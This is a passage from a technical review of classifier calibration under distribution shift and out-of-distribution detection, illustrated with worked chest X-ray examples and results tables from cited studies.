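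Calibration on clear images was also a poor guide to choosing an encoder. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by ECE on clear images and again under cloud. At the third level of cloud, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07 (1 means identical orders, and values near 0 mean unrelated ones). As a group, the satellite encoders were more overconfident than the others under every kind and severity of corruption. Their features also changed less when an image was degraded, which may be why the probe's confidence stayed high. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the two groups also differ in size and design. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all even though its features changed little.

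These corruptions are artificial, and a cloud that hides the ground removes evidence as well as changing the mix of inputs. Still, temperature scaling fails as its construction would predict, and other settings provide similar evidence. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) kept one classifier fixed and varied the test conditions within one data set. Temperature scaling tended to do better on calibration measures, but the results did not support a general claim that the benefit transfers. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) covers networks that classify items linked in a graph, such as papers that cite one another. It argues that the specialised calibration methods for these networks fail in the same way as temperature scaling once the population changes.

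### Training methods, ensembles and unrelated images

Other methods try to prevent excess confidence, or lower confidence by more than the held-out data alone would suggest. Label smoothing changes the targets used in training. Ordinary training has a target of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. With C classes and a smoothing strength λ, the targets become

(1 − λ) × original target + λ / C.

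For two classes and λ = 0.05, the label-smoothing targets are 0.975 and 0.025, so pushing the confidence on a training example beyond 0.975 no longer lowers the loss. Entropy regularisation instead subtracts a multiple of the entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, from the loss. Entropy is highest when the probabilities p_k are equal, so this term penalises the network for concentrating probability on one class.

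An ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained classifiers. If three classifiers estimate the probability of pneumonia from an X-ray as 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the ensemble's estimate is 0.75. When the members agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, the ensemble's confidence falls on the unfamiliar ones, as it should. Density-aware calibration gives each input its own temperature, based on how far the input's features lie from those of the nearest known examples at several layers of the network. Unusual inputs can therefore receive lower confidence.

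Another method adds images unrelated to the task to the calibration set. For a pneumonia classifier, these might be photographs of fabric or bark. The developer labels each photograph as equally likely to belong to every class, then fits the temperature as usual. Suppose ten photographs join the 100 films in the earlier example and the classifier gives them the same scores as the films. Each photograph counts as half a case of pneumonia, so the set now contains the equivalent of 80 cases in 110, and the best confidence drops from 0.75 to 0.73. The drop is larger if the classifier is more confident about the photographs than about the films.

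Roschewitz and colleagues compared all these methods on eight image classification tasks, using 420 trained models. They chose natural shifts because earlier work had shown that findings on artificially corrupted images may not hold elsewhere. The shifts included mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides from new hospitals, animals photographed at new locations, and drawings in place of photographs. They fixed the strengths of label smoothing and entropy regularisation in advance, since a developer could not tune them on an unknown population.

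For single models under shift, adding textures to the calibration set gave the best results on all eight tasks, by both ECE and the Brier score. A texture set about 10% as large as the ordinary calibration set offered a good balance between calibration with and without shift. The textures did not have to resemble the task's images, and they helped with medical scans as well as photographs.

Roschewitz and colleagues also separated the effect of the textures from that of energy-based calibration, which sets a temperature for each input from its raw scores. This method had done very well in earlier tests, but its designers had given it unrelated images that the other methods lacked. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave the other methods the same textures, plain temperature scaling did at least as well. Once they accounted for the textures, they found no significant differences between the recalibration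 methods. Density-aware calibration helped substantially on mammograms, made some methods worse on tissue slides and changed little on chest X-rays.

The training method mattered mainly when networks were not recalibrated afterwards. Networks trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of those their ECE was half that of ordinarily trained networks. Neither technique was as consistent on its own. After post-hoc recalibration, no special training loss consistently beat the ordinary log loss.

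On five of the eight tasks, methods that were better calibrated on the new population tended to be worse calibrated on the original one, most visibly when the calibration set included textures. The worked example suggests a reason. Including textures lowers the classifier's confidence in general, without any information about where it will fail. This helps if accuracy later drops, but leaves the classifier underconfident if accuracy does not drop. Textures may therefore be a poor choice for a hospital whose patients rarely change.

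Pretraining improved calibration in both populations. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned foundation models, large networks already trained on broad collections of images, and found them better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch with every recalibration method tested. A further test indicated that the gain came from the pretraining, not the models' size. Su and colleagues found a partial benefit, with a pretrained network reducing the difference in ECE between new and familiar types from 0.192 to 0.128. Pretraining does not guarantee good calibration, however, since nearly all of the badly calibrated encoders in Lehmann and colleagues' study were pretrained.

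Earlier studies had disagreed about whether ensembles improve calibration. In Roschewitz and colleagues' tests, ensembles of three classifiers were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, with every recalibration method. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift than applying it to the average, but worse calibration on in-distribution data.

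Adding textures harmed ensembles, often under shift and even more so on in-distribution data, probably because averaging already lowers confidence and a further general reduction lowers it too much. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each member before averaging.

The members of an ensemble also have to differ in useful ways. Lehmann and colleagues built ensembles of five linear probes on the same frozen encoder, but these helped only partly under moderate cloud. For one encoder, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the third level of cloud and raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. Since all five probes received the same features, their predictions could differ less than those of separately trained networks. A Gaussian-process probe, which represents uncertainty about the classifier itself, roughly halved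 the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

### Newer methods without target data

Some recent methods need no data from the new population. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, propose one based on the idea that networks rely on fine image detail that changes easily between populations. In each pass through the training data, the method removes fine detail from 5% of the images to encourage the network to rely on shapes. This filtering alone worsens calibration on ordinary images, so the method adds a constraint.

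At each training step, the method computes two gradients, which are the directions in which the network's parameters would have to move to raise each of two losses fastest. The first, g, is for the main classification loss, and the second, c, is for a calibration loss on unfiltered images. If a step that lowers the main loss would raise the calibration loss, so that g·c is negative, the method replaces g with

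g − (g·c / ‖c‖²) × c.

This removes the part of the step that conflicts with calibration, so small steps do not increase the calibration loss on the original images.

The table compares the method with ordinary training on two kinds of shifted data. The first is small photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar corruptions. The second is images of household and office objects in an unfamiliar visual style, such as clip art.

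| ECE | Ordinary training | Ordinary, with temperature scaling | New method | New method, with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs | 0.235 | 0.172 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| Unfamiliar visual style | 0.365 | 0.151 | 0.204 | 0.139 |

Without recalibration, the new method has a large advantage in both tests. With temperature scaling, the advantage remains on corrupted photographs but shrinks to 0.012 on the unfamiliar style. The reduction agrees with Roschewitz and colleagues' finding that special training adds little once a developer recalibrates. Many of the artificial corruptions mainly alter fine detail, which favours a method that trains networks to ignore it.

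Results on tissue slides from a new hospital are harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues report two different ECEs for the method, 0.0236 and 0.0114. An older technique that trains on blends of images reached 0.0205 with temperature scaling, which falls between the two. In a separate test with a transformer network, the new method had a lower ECE than ordinary training (0.101 against 0.163) but also lower accuracy (76% against 82%). The main comparisons omit ensembles and textures, the two strategies that did best in Roschewitz and colleagues' tests, so the method's advantage over simple alternatives under natural shifts is unproven.

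Zhang and colleagues' results also show that temperature scaling can worsen calibration. On corrupted images in 200 classes, it raised the ECE of one network with standard training from 0.258 to 0.362. This would happen if the network was underconfident on clean images, because the fitted temperature would then be below 1 and would raise confidence on every image. For another network, it cut the ECE on the same corrupted images from 0.355 to 0.143.

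*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) modifies temperature scaling so that the correction depends on each confidence's rank. It reports lower error even under severe shift, provided the order of the confidences stays roughly the same, which it calls a mild assumption. Su and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that, because confidence became much worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones on new types of familiar classes.

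### Labels on which people disagree

Calibration can also fail when the inputs stay the same but the source of the labels changes. Suppose 60 of 100 radiologists see pneumonia on a film. The majority label is pneumonia, and a classifier that gives such films a 0.95 probability of pneumonia may be calibrated for majority votes. But only 60% of individual radiologists would agree with that label. Moving from majority votes to individual judgements changes the probability of a label given the input, so it is a form of concept shift.

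Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured the effect using photographs with about 51 human labels each and sentence pairs with 100 each. For each pair, people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Dogah fitted one temperature to the majority labels and another to the full distribution of human answers, then scored both against the full distribution on other examples. The temperature fitted to majority labels gave a worse Brier score in all nine combinations of model and data set, by an average of 0.003 for photographs and 0.079 for sentence pairs. Isotonic regression gave similar results.

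For sentences, the temperature fitted to the full distribution of labels was roughly two to three and a half times as high as the one fitted to majority labels. Disagreement between people probably isn't the only cause. The models were also overconfident when Dogah scored them against majority labels, with an ECE on the sentence pairs between 0.09 and 0.24 after temperature scaling. The difference for photographs better isolates the effect of changing the labels, and it is small because people rarely disagree about the photographs.

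### Language models as classifiers

A language model can act as a classifier if a developer gives it a question with a fixed list of answers and reads off the probability it assigns to each. Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model for such a task, a form of post-training that can harm calibration. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked Llama3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, while fine-tuning it on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. The model's ECE was lowest early in fine-tuning and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

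Xie and colleagues' remedy keeps a copy of the model from the early stage and penalises the final model if its probabilities move far from those of the copy. A second penalty does the same with predictions derived from the copy's internal features. To test calibration under shift, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, and then applied it to three other sets.

| Test questions | Error rate, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, with the early copy |
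|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (training task) | 0.072 | 0.065 | 0.017 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.076 | 0.067 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 0.202 | 0.183 | 0.093 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.279 | 0.254 | 0.125 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the model's ECE is about nine-tenths of its error rate on every set. A model that was always certain would have an ECE equal to its error rate, so this one is close to certain on all of them. Its calibration looks acceptable on ARC-Easy mainly because it makes few mistakes there.

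The change of task explains little of the high ECE on ARC-Challenge. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ARC-Challenge itself in the ordinary way, its ECE there was 0.172, compared with 0.183 when they fine-tuned it on ARC-Easy. On SciQ, the ECE was 0.064 after fine-tuning on SciQ and 0.067 after fine-tuning on ARC-Easy.

The early copy roughly halved the ECE on the two harder sets, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 79.8% to 77.6%. The ECE does not measure such a drop. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) audits recalibration across domains for language models that judge answers. It relies mainly on the Brier score and the log loss so that an uninformative predictor does not score well.

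The change of task mattered much more for models trained with the early copy. On ARC-Challenge, such a model had an ECE of 0.036 when fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge itself and 0.093 when fine-tuned on ARC-Easy. The method removed much of the overconfidence without data from the new task, but removing most of the remaining calibration error required training on labelled questions from that task.

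## Correcting confidence with data from the new population

Once a hospital starts using a classifier, it collects films from its own patients. Most of these films lack a confirmed diagnosis, but they still show how the new inputs differ from the old ones. Films without diagnoses are not enough to identify which kind of shift caused the difference, so any correction based on them also needs an assumption about what stayed the same. The hospital can test some of these assumptions with a few new diagnoses.

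### Weighting the old films

Under covariate shift, a given film still has the same chance of showing pneumonia, and only the mix of films changes. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each old film x the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The hospital then recalibrates on the weighted films, for example by choosing the temperature with the lowest weighted log loss.

The hospital knows neither p nor q, but it can estimate their ratio by training a second classifier to tell old films from new ones. If this classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a film probability d of being new, the film's weight is d/(1 − d). In the earlier example of sharp and blurred films, suppose there are 1,000 old films with confidence 0.8, half of them sharp, and 1,000 new ones, 100 of them sharp. Of the 600 sharp films, 100 are new, so d is 1/6 and the weight is 0.2. Of the 1,400 blurred films,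 900 are new, which gives a weight of 1.8. Weighting the old films this way lowers the pneumonia classifier's accuracy at this confidence level from 0.80 to the 0.68 calculated earlier. Under covariate shift, this is its accuracy on the new films, so the hospital can find that accuracy without diagnosing any of them.

The method becomes unreliable when a few films carry most of the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted films that would give an equally precise estimate:

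effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size for the 1,000 old films above is about 610. It can be much smaller. If bedside films, taken of patients too ill to stand, make up 1% of the old films and 90% of the new ones, the ten old bedside films each get a weight of 90 and the other 990 get about 0.1, so the effective sample size is 12. The standard error of an estimated accuracy of 80% is then 11 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 1,000 equally weighted films. Capping the weights at 10 would raise the effective sample size to about 40, but bedside films would then count as half of the new population instead of 90%. If the old data contain no bedside films, weighting cannot estimate the classifier's accuracy on them.

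The weights become useless if the second classifier can separate old films from new ones almost perfectly, as it can when the new hospital prints its name in the corner of each film. The hospital can hide the corner, but it then has to assume that covariate shift holds using only the rest of the film.

The effective sample size can reveal poor overlap between the populations, but it does not test the covariate shift assumption. In the earlier example of two hospitals with the same films, shadows became rarer because pneumonia became rarer. The weights are mild, 0.46 for films with a shadow and 1.18 for the rest, and the effective sample size is 911 out of 1,000. Weighted recalibration would still leave the confidence at 0.8 for films whose true probability of pneumonia is now 0.17.

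Even when the assumption is plausible, the benefit is uncertain. Moreo tested two weighting methods from 2020, CPCS and TransCal, on language models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The models were trained on reviews from one site, then tested on increasing shares of reviews from another. Overall, neither method beat Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to old labelled data and ignores the new reviews. Both beat it when the models were trained on business reviews and the new reviews were about films, the case where recalibration on old data did worst. Estimating the weights adds noise, which may outweigh the benefit of weighting when the shift is small.

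### Matching confidence levels instead of inputs

Importance weighting tries to make the old inputs resemble the new ones in every respect, but calibration requires less. It is enough to meet the condition of Dong and colleagues described earlier, that the average true probability at each confidence level stays the same. Their Expectation Consistency Loss penalises departures from this condition during training:

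loss = Σ (m_b / m) × |old average_b − new average_b|.

Here m_b is the number of the m new inputs that fall into confidence bin b, and each average is over the estimated true probabilities in that bin. For the sharp and blurred films, the old average at the 0.8 level is 0.80 and the new average is 0.68, a gap of 0.12. Training can close this gap by giving sharp and blurred films different confidences. The formula has no weights that could become very large.

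Dong and colleagues estimate the true probabilities with a second output layer trained on the old labels, so its estimates for unfamiliar inputs are extrapolations. If the layer is overconfident on new inputs, the loss can be close to zero while the classifier is still badly calibrated, and unlabelled data is not enough to detect the error.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on two collections of handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS) and one of house numbers in street photographs (SVHN). They trained a small network on any two of these and applied it to the third. The table gives the ECE, averaged over ten runs.

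| New collection | Temperature scaling on old data | Importance weighting (TransCal) | Expectation Consistency Loss | Calibration with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.277 | 0.269 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| USPS | 0.227 | 0.218 | 0.081 | 0.015 |
| SVHN | 0.613 | 0.637 | 0.215 | 0.010 |

The new method cut the error by about two-thirds, while importance weighting barely helped. Some rival methods did better than importance weighting. One that blends new images into artificial labelled examples reached an error of 0.091 on MNIST, and one that trains for the worst plausible shift reached 0.237 on SVHN, a collection of house numbers. The remaining error on house numbers is still about twenty times the error achieved with labels from the new collection. Covariate shift is a fair description of the change, because a picture of a 7 shows a 7 in any collection. But handwritten digits and house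 numbers look so different that the old labels are weak evidence about the new pictures.

### Recovering the new class frequencies

Under label shift, the classifier's error rates within each class stay the same. Suppose it flags 90% of pneumonia films (its sensitivity) and 20% of healthy ones (its false positive rate), and at the new hospital it flags 27% of all films. If π is the share of patients with pneumonia, then

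0.27 = 0.9 × π + 0.2 × (1 − π), so π = (0.27 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.10.

Of 1,000 patients, 100 have pneumonia, and the classifier flags 90 of them and 180 of the 900 healthy ones. Counting flags would therefore give 270 cases of pneumonia, almost three times the true number. With more classes, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations. Their coefficients come from the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each label to films of each true class. Once the hospital has the new frequencies, it can correct the odds for every film.

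This method does not require calibrated confidences, but the classifier must separate the classes well, because any sampling error in the share of flagged films is divided by the difference between the sensitivity and the false positive rate, here 0.7. With 1,000 new films, the estimate of 10% has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the sensitivity were 0.6 and the false positive rate 0.5, the standard error would be 16 points.

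Unlabelled films can sometimes refute the label shift assumption. If the classifier flagged only 15% of the new films, the formula would give a negative frequency, which in a large sample means that at least one of the two rates has changed. The full range of scores allows a stricter test, because under label shift the distribution of new scores must be a mixture of the old distributions for pneumonia and healthy films. But a good fit does not prove the assumption. If pneumonia is at 10% and a new scanner raises the false positive rate to 0.3, the classifier flags 36% of films and the formula gives a frequency of 23%. The hospital would then conclude that 57% of flagged patients have pneumonia, when only 25% do.

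The main alternative, an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, uses the probabilities themselves. It alternates between correcting every film's odds with the current estimate of the class frequencies and averaging the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate.

For example, suppose half of the old patients had pneumonia. A calibrated classifier with the two rates above would give flagged films a pneumonia probability of 0.82 and the others 0.11. With 27% of the new films flagged, the average probability across the new films is 0.30. Correcting the odds for a frequency of 30% lowers the average to 0.22. Repeating the correction with each new average gives 0.17 in the next round and eventually settles at 0.10, the same estimate as from the confusion matrix.

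Suppose the classifier is overconfident and gives the two groups 0.95 and 0.05 instead. It flags the same films, so the confusion matrix still gives 10%. The EM algorithm converges to 24% because it treats each flag as much stronger evidence than it is.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, therefore recalibrate on the old data first. Their version of temperature scaling also adds a constant to each class's score, which corrects a bias towards particular classes. The EM algorithm uses the probabilities of all the classes, so with more than two classes it needs multiclass calibration, which is the definition of calibration used in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020).

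Moreo's tests support recalibrating first, with exceptions. The tests covered ten data sets, with 100 test samples of 250 cases for each, and class frequencies ranged anywhere between 0 and 1. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier known for poor calibration, is the hardest case for EM. Recalibration cut EM's average error in the class frequency from 12.5 to 5.4 percentage points on a set of white wines, but raised it from 10.3 to 13.0 on a set of red wines.

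Moreo also ran these methods on the review data, which had covariate shift. Simply counting positive labels tended to beat the EM algorithm and two other estimators designed for label shift. The rankings were nearly reversed between the two kinds of shift, so a hospital that corrects for the wrong kind may do worse than if it made no correction.

### Measuring calibration error without new labels

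With the class frequencies, one can also estimate how miscalibrated a classifier is on the new population. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, do this by applying Bayes' rule at each score. The frequency of a class among new films with a given score is

ω × (share of old films with that class and score) / (share of new films with that score),

where ω is the class's new frequency divided by its old one. Suppose pneumonia falls from 50% to 5% of patients, so ω is 0.1. If 80 old pneumonia films had a score of 0.8, and 46 films in an equally large new sample have that score, the estimated frequency is 0.1 × 80/46, or 0.17. The gap from 0.8 is the calibration error at that level. LaSCal chooses the temperature that minimises the average of such gaps.

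The estimate again assumes label shift, and it is accurate only if the class frequencies it uses are accurate. On tissue slides, it stayed close to the true calibration error as the ratio of healthy to cancerous samples moved from 5:1 to 1:4. It was least accurate with 1,000 samples, where it tended to overstate the error. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest using about 4,000 samples for an accurate estimate.

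The LaSCal paper compares its method with others on four data sets, using new populations in which every class is equally common. The table gives the calibration error for all classes, calculated from squared gaps, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four networks.

| Data | Temperature scaling on old data | EM after recalibration | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 4.88 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
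| Photographs, 100 classes | 28.54 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon reviews, 5 ratings | 6.10 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| Wildlife cameras, 20 species | 17.33 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

LaSCal's large advantage on 100 classes should be interpreted with caution. When 100 classes are equally common, a classifier that gives each of them a probability of 1% has no calibration error by this measure but is useless. Higher temperatures bring probabilities closer to equal, and LaSCal's temperatures on this data set were considerably higher than those of related methods. Popordanoska and colleagues suspect that the optimisation caused these high temperatures. In Moreo's label shift tests, LaSCal also ranked lower on the Brier score than on calibration error.

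A single temperature also cannot change the predicted label, which a change in class frequencies often requires. With two classes, it can lower a confidence of 0.8 to just above 0.5, but the pneumonia probability for the film in the example should be 0.17, which changes the label. Correcting the odds can achieve this. In Moreo's tests of calibration under label shift, recalibrating the probabilities before running the EM algorithm had the best average rank of 16 methods. Using LaSCal for that recalibration often made EM unstable, probably, Moreo suggests, because EM requires probabilities calibrated for the old population and LaSCal calibrates them for the new one.

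### A few new labels

In the simulation by Sun and colleagues, the best approach combined recalibration on old data with class frequencies estimated from new labels. They derived that making the remaining squared error ten times smaller requires about ten times as many new labels with this combined approach, and about 32 times as many when recalibrating from scratch with their binning method. These rates assume label shift and, for the combined approach, enough old data.

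They also point out that methods using only unlabelled inputs achieve the same rate as the combined approach. Labels therefore add little to the estimate of the class frequencies when many unlabelled films are available. Their distinctive value is in testing the label shift assumption. If a hospital confirms 100 diagnoses and 10 of the patients have pneumonia, the 90 healthy ones give the false positive rate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 would probably be noticeable. The estimate of sensitivity from the ten pneumonia films is much less precise, with a standard error of about 9 points. Recalibrating from scratch takes more labels but does not require the label shift assumption, so the extra labels may be justified if a new scanner arrived at the same time as the epidemic.

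### Frequencies that keep changing

During an epidemic, the frequency of pneumonia changes from week to week, and the hospital cannot wait for a large sample before correcting its probabilities. Applied to a single film, the confusion matrix formula gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of that frequency. A flagged film gives (1 − 0.2)/0.7, or 114%, and an unflagged one gives −29%. Neither is a possible frequency, but if 27% of films are flagged, the estimates average 10%, the true frequency.

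Under label shift, a classifier's error rate is the average of its known error rates within each class, weighted by the current class frequencies. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (2021) uses this relationship to estimate the error rate without labels and keep adjusting the classifier to reduce it.

A longer window of past data gives a more precise estimate of the frequency but responds more slowly to an outbreak. The standard error is 2 points with the last 1,000 films and 6 with the last 100. Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, treat the problem as tracking a moving average, and their method needs no advance knowledge of how fast the frequencies drift. They prove that the gap between its total loss and that of the best choice at every moment grows as slowly as possible. In their experiments, accuracy was often 1–3% higher than with earlier methods.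 *Label Shift Meets Online Learning* argues that earlier adaptations of offline methods estimate the frequencies inconsistently and rely on convexity, a mathematical condition that does not hold.

In *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, Jeong, An and colleagues (2026) use a separate, calibrated classifier only to estimate the class frequencies, and adapt the main classifier to them. They divide the resulting error into a part that vanishes over time as more data arrive and a part that remains, which depends on how well the separate classifier is calibrated. Finer calibration levels preserve more information but leave fewer labelled cases for each level, so the paper proposes a way to balance the two.

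### Predicting accuracy without labels

Before correcting a classifier, a hospital may want to know whether it still works. The simplest estimate of its accuracy on the new films is its average confidence on them. This estimate is exact if the classifier is calibrated on those films, but the classifier may no longer be calibrated after the shift.

Two methods correct this estimate with old labelled data. One uses the confidence threshold that Garg and colleagues proposed, and assumes that the share of cases above the threshold will still match accuracy in the new population. The other, called difference of confidence, draws many samples from the old data and learns how changes in average confidence relate to changes in accuracy. It assumes that the same relation holds for the real shift, so the shifts between samples have to resemble the real one.

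Agreement between models is a third source of evidence. The hospital trains several networks in the same way and uses the rate at which two of them agree to estimate their accuracy. Suppose 80% of such networks answer "pneumonia" for each film in some group. Two random networks agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If 80% of the films do show pneumonia, a random network is right with the same probability, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If only 60% do, its accuracy falls to 0.56, but agreement stays at 0.68. The method therefore assumes that the networks' votes are calibrated on the new population, and it cannot detect mistakes that the networks share.

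In Moreo's tests on reviews, the simplest alternative assumed that accuracy had not changed. For one model trained on business reviews and tested on short film reviews, this estimate was off by 11.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for the confidence threshold and 5.7 for difference of confidence. When the same model was trained on short film reviews and tested on longer ones, assuming no change was off by only 2.5 points and the confidence threshold by 5.4. No method fully compensated for the largest covariate shifts.

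Moreo's proof that calibration, class-frequency estimation and accuracy prediction are equivalent also shows how to convert one into another. The average of calibrated probabilities is the class frequency. Accuracy also gives the class frequency if the films are split by predicted label, because the patients with pneumonia are those correctly flagged plus those wrongly left unflagged. In the earlier example, the classifier is right on 90 of the 270 flagged films and wrong on 10 of the 730 others, so 100 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia.

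The proof assumes perfect methods, and real ones can become much less accurate when converted. In Moreo's tests under covariate shift, averaging TransCal's probabilities gave the best estimates of class frequency, but TransCal was among the worst methods at predicting accuracy. Its errors seem to cancel across a whole sample, but not within the flagged and unflagged films separately. Difference of confidence converted better. When used for calibration, it was among the best methods under covariate shift, ahead of those designed for calibration, but it fell behind them under label shift.

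## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Recalibration adjusts confidence for a whole population. It does little for a single X-ray of a collapsed lung among a thousand ordinary films, because neither of the classifier's labels fits it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to identify individual inputs that come from another population, so that a radiologist, for example, can look at them first.

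### A score and a threshold

Most detectors give each input a familiarity score, which should be high if the input resembles the training data, and flag the input if its score is below a threshold. Developers usually have no examples of unfamiliar inputs when they set the threshold, so they base it on the share of familiar inputs they are willing to flag by mistake.

Researchers compare detectors mainly by two measures. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random familiar input has a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.92 and 0.60. The familiar input has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The other measure, FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that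 the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the proportion of flags that are correct does. If 10 of 1,000 films are unfamiliar and the FPR@95 is 60%, the detector flags 4 of the 10, along with about 50 familiar films.

The simplest familiarity score is the classifier's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline for later methods to beat. Researchers call it the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

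MSP(x) = max_k exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j),

where f_k is the raw score for class k.

The MSP depends only on the differences between raw scores. Scores of 2.2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.90, and so do scores of 12.2 and 10. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) introduced a score that also reflects their size:

energy score(x) = T log Σ_k exp(f_k / T).

With T = 1, the energy score is 2.3 for the first pair and 12.3 for the second. If familiar films usually have at least one large raw score, a film with scores of 2.2 and 0 has an unusually low energy score, even though its confidence is ordinary. The energy is the negative of this score, so *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) describes it as lower for observed data than for unobserved data.

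Other scores use the network's features, the list of numbers e(x) that it computes just before the raw scores. A common example, according to Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, is the Mahalanobis score:

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average feature list for class c, and the matrix Σ describes how much the features vary within a class, both individually and together. The score measures the distance to the nearest class, giving more weight to deviations in features that vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A film that differs from the class average by 2 units in only the first feature has a squared distance of 1, while one that differs by 2 units in only the second has a squared distance of 16.

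A generative model can also score inputs, without a classifier. It learns the distribution of the training inputs and scores each new input x by its estimated log density, log p(x).

### High confidence far from the data

Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such networks assign nearly 100% confidence to their predictions on inputs far from the training data.

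A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. A straight ray from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, every raw score changes at a constant rate with distance, so the gap between the largest score and the others keeps growing and the confidence approaches 1.

Suppose a classifier has two classes whose raw scores differ by 2a at distance a. Its confidence is then 1 / (1 + e^(−2a)), which is 0.88 at a = 1, 0.98 at a = 2 and 0.998 at a = 3. If all the training inputs lie within distance 1, the classifier is most confident where it has no training data. The theorem holds for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have raw scores that change in exactly the same way within a region.

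Temperature scaling only shifts the effect to larger values of a. At T = 2, the confidence in the example reaches 0.998 at a = 6 instead of a = 3. Hein and colleagues conclude that methods that use only the classifier's outputs cannot identify such inputs. The Mahalanobis distance avoids this failure because it grows with the features. The gap between raw scores can grow without limit only if the features do too.

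Some networks avoid this kind of overconfidence. In a radial basis function network, each raw score is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Far from the data, all the raw scores approach zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU network. Far from the data, the extra class dominates the original classes, so confidence in those classes cannot become arbitrarily high.

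The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, but meaningless images can still produce high confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Its confidence still separated real digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was usually even higher for real digits. Confidence scores can therefore be far too high as probabilities and still rank most familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones.

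### Uncertain labels and unusual features

Li and colleagues argue that classifier-based detection has a deeper problem than badly chosen scores. A low MSP indicates that the classifier is uncertain which of its labels applies, and a large Mahalanobis distance indicates that the features are unusual, but neither means that the input comes from another population. Training only on familiar classes does not require a classifier to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

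In one experiment, a network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks did so with 95% accuracy. The Mahalanobis score was then used to distinguish pictures of dogs from pictures of those three classes, and its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Distinguishing cats from airplanes and trucks does not require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Scores based on the classifier's outputs cannot recover the difference, because the network computes its outputs from the same features.

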